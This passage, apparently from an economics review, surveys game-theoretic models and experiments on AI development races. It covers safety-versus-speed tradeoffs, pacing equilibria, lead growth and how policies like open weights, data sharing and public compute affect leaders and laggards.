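The models so far treat effort as money, but a developer can also gain speed by taking less care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) studied this choice in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams differ in capability, and each decides once how much care to take. More care makes a disaster less likely but slows the team down. The danger usually increases with the number of teams. It can also increase when teams know each other's capabilities, because a team that learns it is in a close race has more to gain from taking less care.

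Each team in that model makes only one decision, so no team can react to falling behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two countries whose knowledge grows partly by chance, so the one behind can catch up. In every period, each country either deploys the technology or waits to understand it better. A country that deploys can choose a less capable but safer version.

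A laggard waits if it is far behind or does not much mind losing. A capable laggard that badly wants to stop its opponent from winning may instead deploy an unsafe system, because this is its only chance. If the laggard catches up, the danger falls in this hostile case, because it can compete without such a gamble, but rises when the rivals are less hostile.

Better safety research can therefore backfire. If it makes a risky version of the technology somewhat safer, a country that would have waited may deploy it. Stafford and colleagues find that this problem ends once the technology is safe enough, and that this point comes sooner when rivals are more hostile.

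Fear of a disaster does not always restrain a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), both sides suffer the damage from a disaster no matter who goes first, so that damage can affect the choice between going first and going second only if waiting makes the disaster less likely.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to improve their AI while knowledge about safety advances at a steady rate. Whenever the better system is ahead of that knowledge, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves so that safety knowledge can keep up.

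In one illustration, safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and a firm's own progress affects its profit twice as strongly as its rival's does. If the hazard rate (how likely a disaster is per unit of time) is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on that rate. Below 0.5, two tied firms cannot sustain pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so what each firm does depends on what it expects the other to do. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium, but unconditional racing is not.

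When one firm is ahead in the pacing equilibrium, the laggard races to catch up. The leader may pause until it does, because firms that are level can slow down together. But the leader pauses only if it expects the laggard to slow down after catching up. In an example with a small lead, slowing down for a rival that never stops racing lowers the leader's payoff by about 1.5%. The leader may also keep going if safety is too far behind.

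This differs from the tug-of-war, where rivals work hardest when they are level. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model share a reason to hold back, and holding back can become easier when the trailing firm catches up.

Pacing is harder when a firm can work on a model in secret before deploying it, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. With the same values, lowering the constant hazard rate from 0.9 to 0.6 shortens the longest delay that still allows pacing by more than 85%. Leading AI developers already use models internally before releasing them, so a promise to slow down would be hard to check from public releases alone.

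### How much does the contest add to speed?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers moving from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human scientists. In its illustrative calibration, they take 18 months when racing and 69 months under the common rule that would be best for them jointly. The chance of catastrophe is 75% when they race and about 4% under that rule.

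These figures come from a scenario and depend heavily on its assumptions, including that computing power keeps doubling every six months even while developers hold back. By Gan's formula, stretching the period to 69 months means cutting capability research from 50% of a developer's computing power to about 0.06%, which is closer to a long pause than to a slower race.

Gan holds safety research at 5% of computing power in the main version. Raising it to 25% for every developer lowers the chance of catastrophe under racing from 75% to about 54%. This helps much less than slowing down, because every developer still gains as much from speed.

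For the same reason, Gan expects developers to slow down little under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. A developer that slows down alone also achieves much less than a rule that binds all developers, because its rivals slow down only partly.

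The model cannot show how a lead changes effort. The developers are equally strong, and each chooses one level of research for the whole period, so none can speed up or give up after falling behind.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. It distinguishes this calendar lag from the catch-up time, or how long the leader could stop and still stay ahead. In the earlier table of rivals moving at different speeds, a leader nine months ahead by the calendar could stop for 18 months if its rival kept to the old pace. A leader could use the catch-up time for safety research, but it has less of it if its discoveries spread to the follower.

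More rivals also change how developers divide their resources. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that each decide once how to split limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total, a larger share of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects the arrival of AI with human-level general abilities to leave it worse off.

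### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play an AI race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also had a higher immediate payoff, but they raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one.

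Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful, but they found no significant difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so.

They also conclude that falling behind makes players less careful, but the evidence is mixed. When both players had just chosen the safe option, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%. That result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. When a player had just chosen the unsafe option and the opponent had not, the same estimates imply that each step of lead raised those odds by about 19%. Falling behind may therefore matter less than the title suggests.

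*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested language models in the same race and found that their strategies were more extreme than people's. This could matter if developers let AI systems make more of their decisions, but the game is far simpler than those decisions.

### When a lead grows faster than it leaks

Most of the evidence that AI leads fade comes from a time when people did nearly all the research. On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that this would change quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down by a large amount. By their definition, this arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before this update, even the author with the earliest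 forecast had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

The update rests mainly on METR's estimate for Anthropic, which does not show whether the developer in front gains more than its rivals.

A lead grows only if the leader adds to it faster than copying and staff moves reduce it. Suppose better AI lets the leader add 15% to its lead each month, while copying and staff moves remove 10%. The lead then grows by 5% a month and doubles in about 14 months. If they remove 20% instead, the lead shrinks by 5% a month and halves in about the same time. A leader that keeps its best models for internal use could reduce copying enough to turn a shrinking lead into a growing one.

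The laggard would then give up once the lead was larger than anything it could hope to win. Before that, nearly level developers would compete much harder than current revenue could justify, because the winner might never face serious competition again. Heavy spending in 2026 is therefore compatible with both a race that continues indefinitely and one that is about to end.

### Rules that already help one side

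Public computing power can help developers that are behind, but only if there is enough of it. If a head start is worth ten times the prize, cutting it to nine times still leaves the laggard with no reason to compete. Europe's planned €20 billion is about what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend every ten days. It could support universities and specialized companies, but it would hardly change the contest between the leaders.

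Requiring leading companies to share data also helps laggards. In September 2025, a US judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, such sharing can stop a market from tipping to one company. But in Hagiu and Wright's model, it gives newcomers less reason to compete before they receive the data.

Open weights reduce a leader's advantage by letting others build on a finished model. The European Union's AI Act encourages open weights by exempting some open models from documentation duties, though not those that pose systemic risks. Gan considers an ideal case in which every developer publishes its findings immediately. No developer can then get ahead, and they all slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule.

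Actual open-weight releases fall well short of this, because developers publish them late and keep much of their research private. A developer can still profit from being first for several months. The theory then predicts a result like the one in the example where a head start lasts one round. Developers would put less effort into getting ahead, and whoever is behind would work harder.

The leading developers' terms of service forbid customers from using a model's outputs to train a competing model. If developers could enforce this limit on distillation, leads would last longer. In the eight-round example, making a lead permanent instead of temporary more than doubles effort in round one but lowers the laggard's effort in round two. A limit introduced when one developer is already ahead would discourage its rivals, and it would come too late for the prospect of a lasting lead to increase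 earlier effort.

Government purchasing can also favor past winners. US agencies normally consider past performance when they award large contracts, although they may not count the lack of a record against a new bidder. The rules therefore give a company with a good record a head start. By Meyer's argument, a small head start raises total effort if the companies are nearly equal, but can lower it if one of them is already much stronger.
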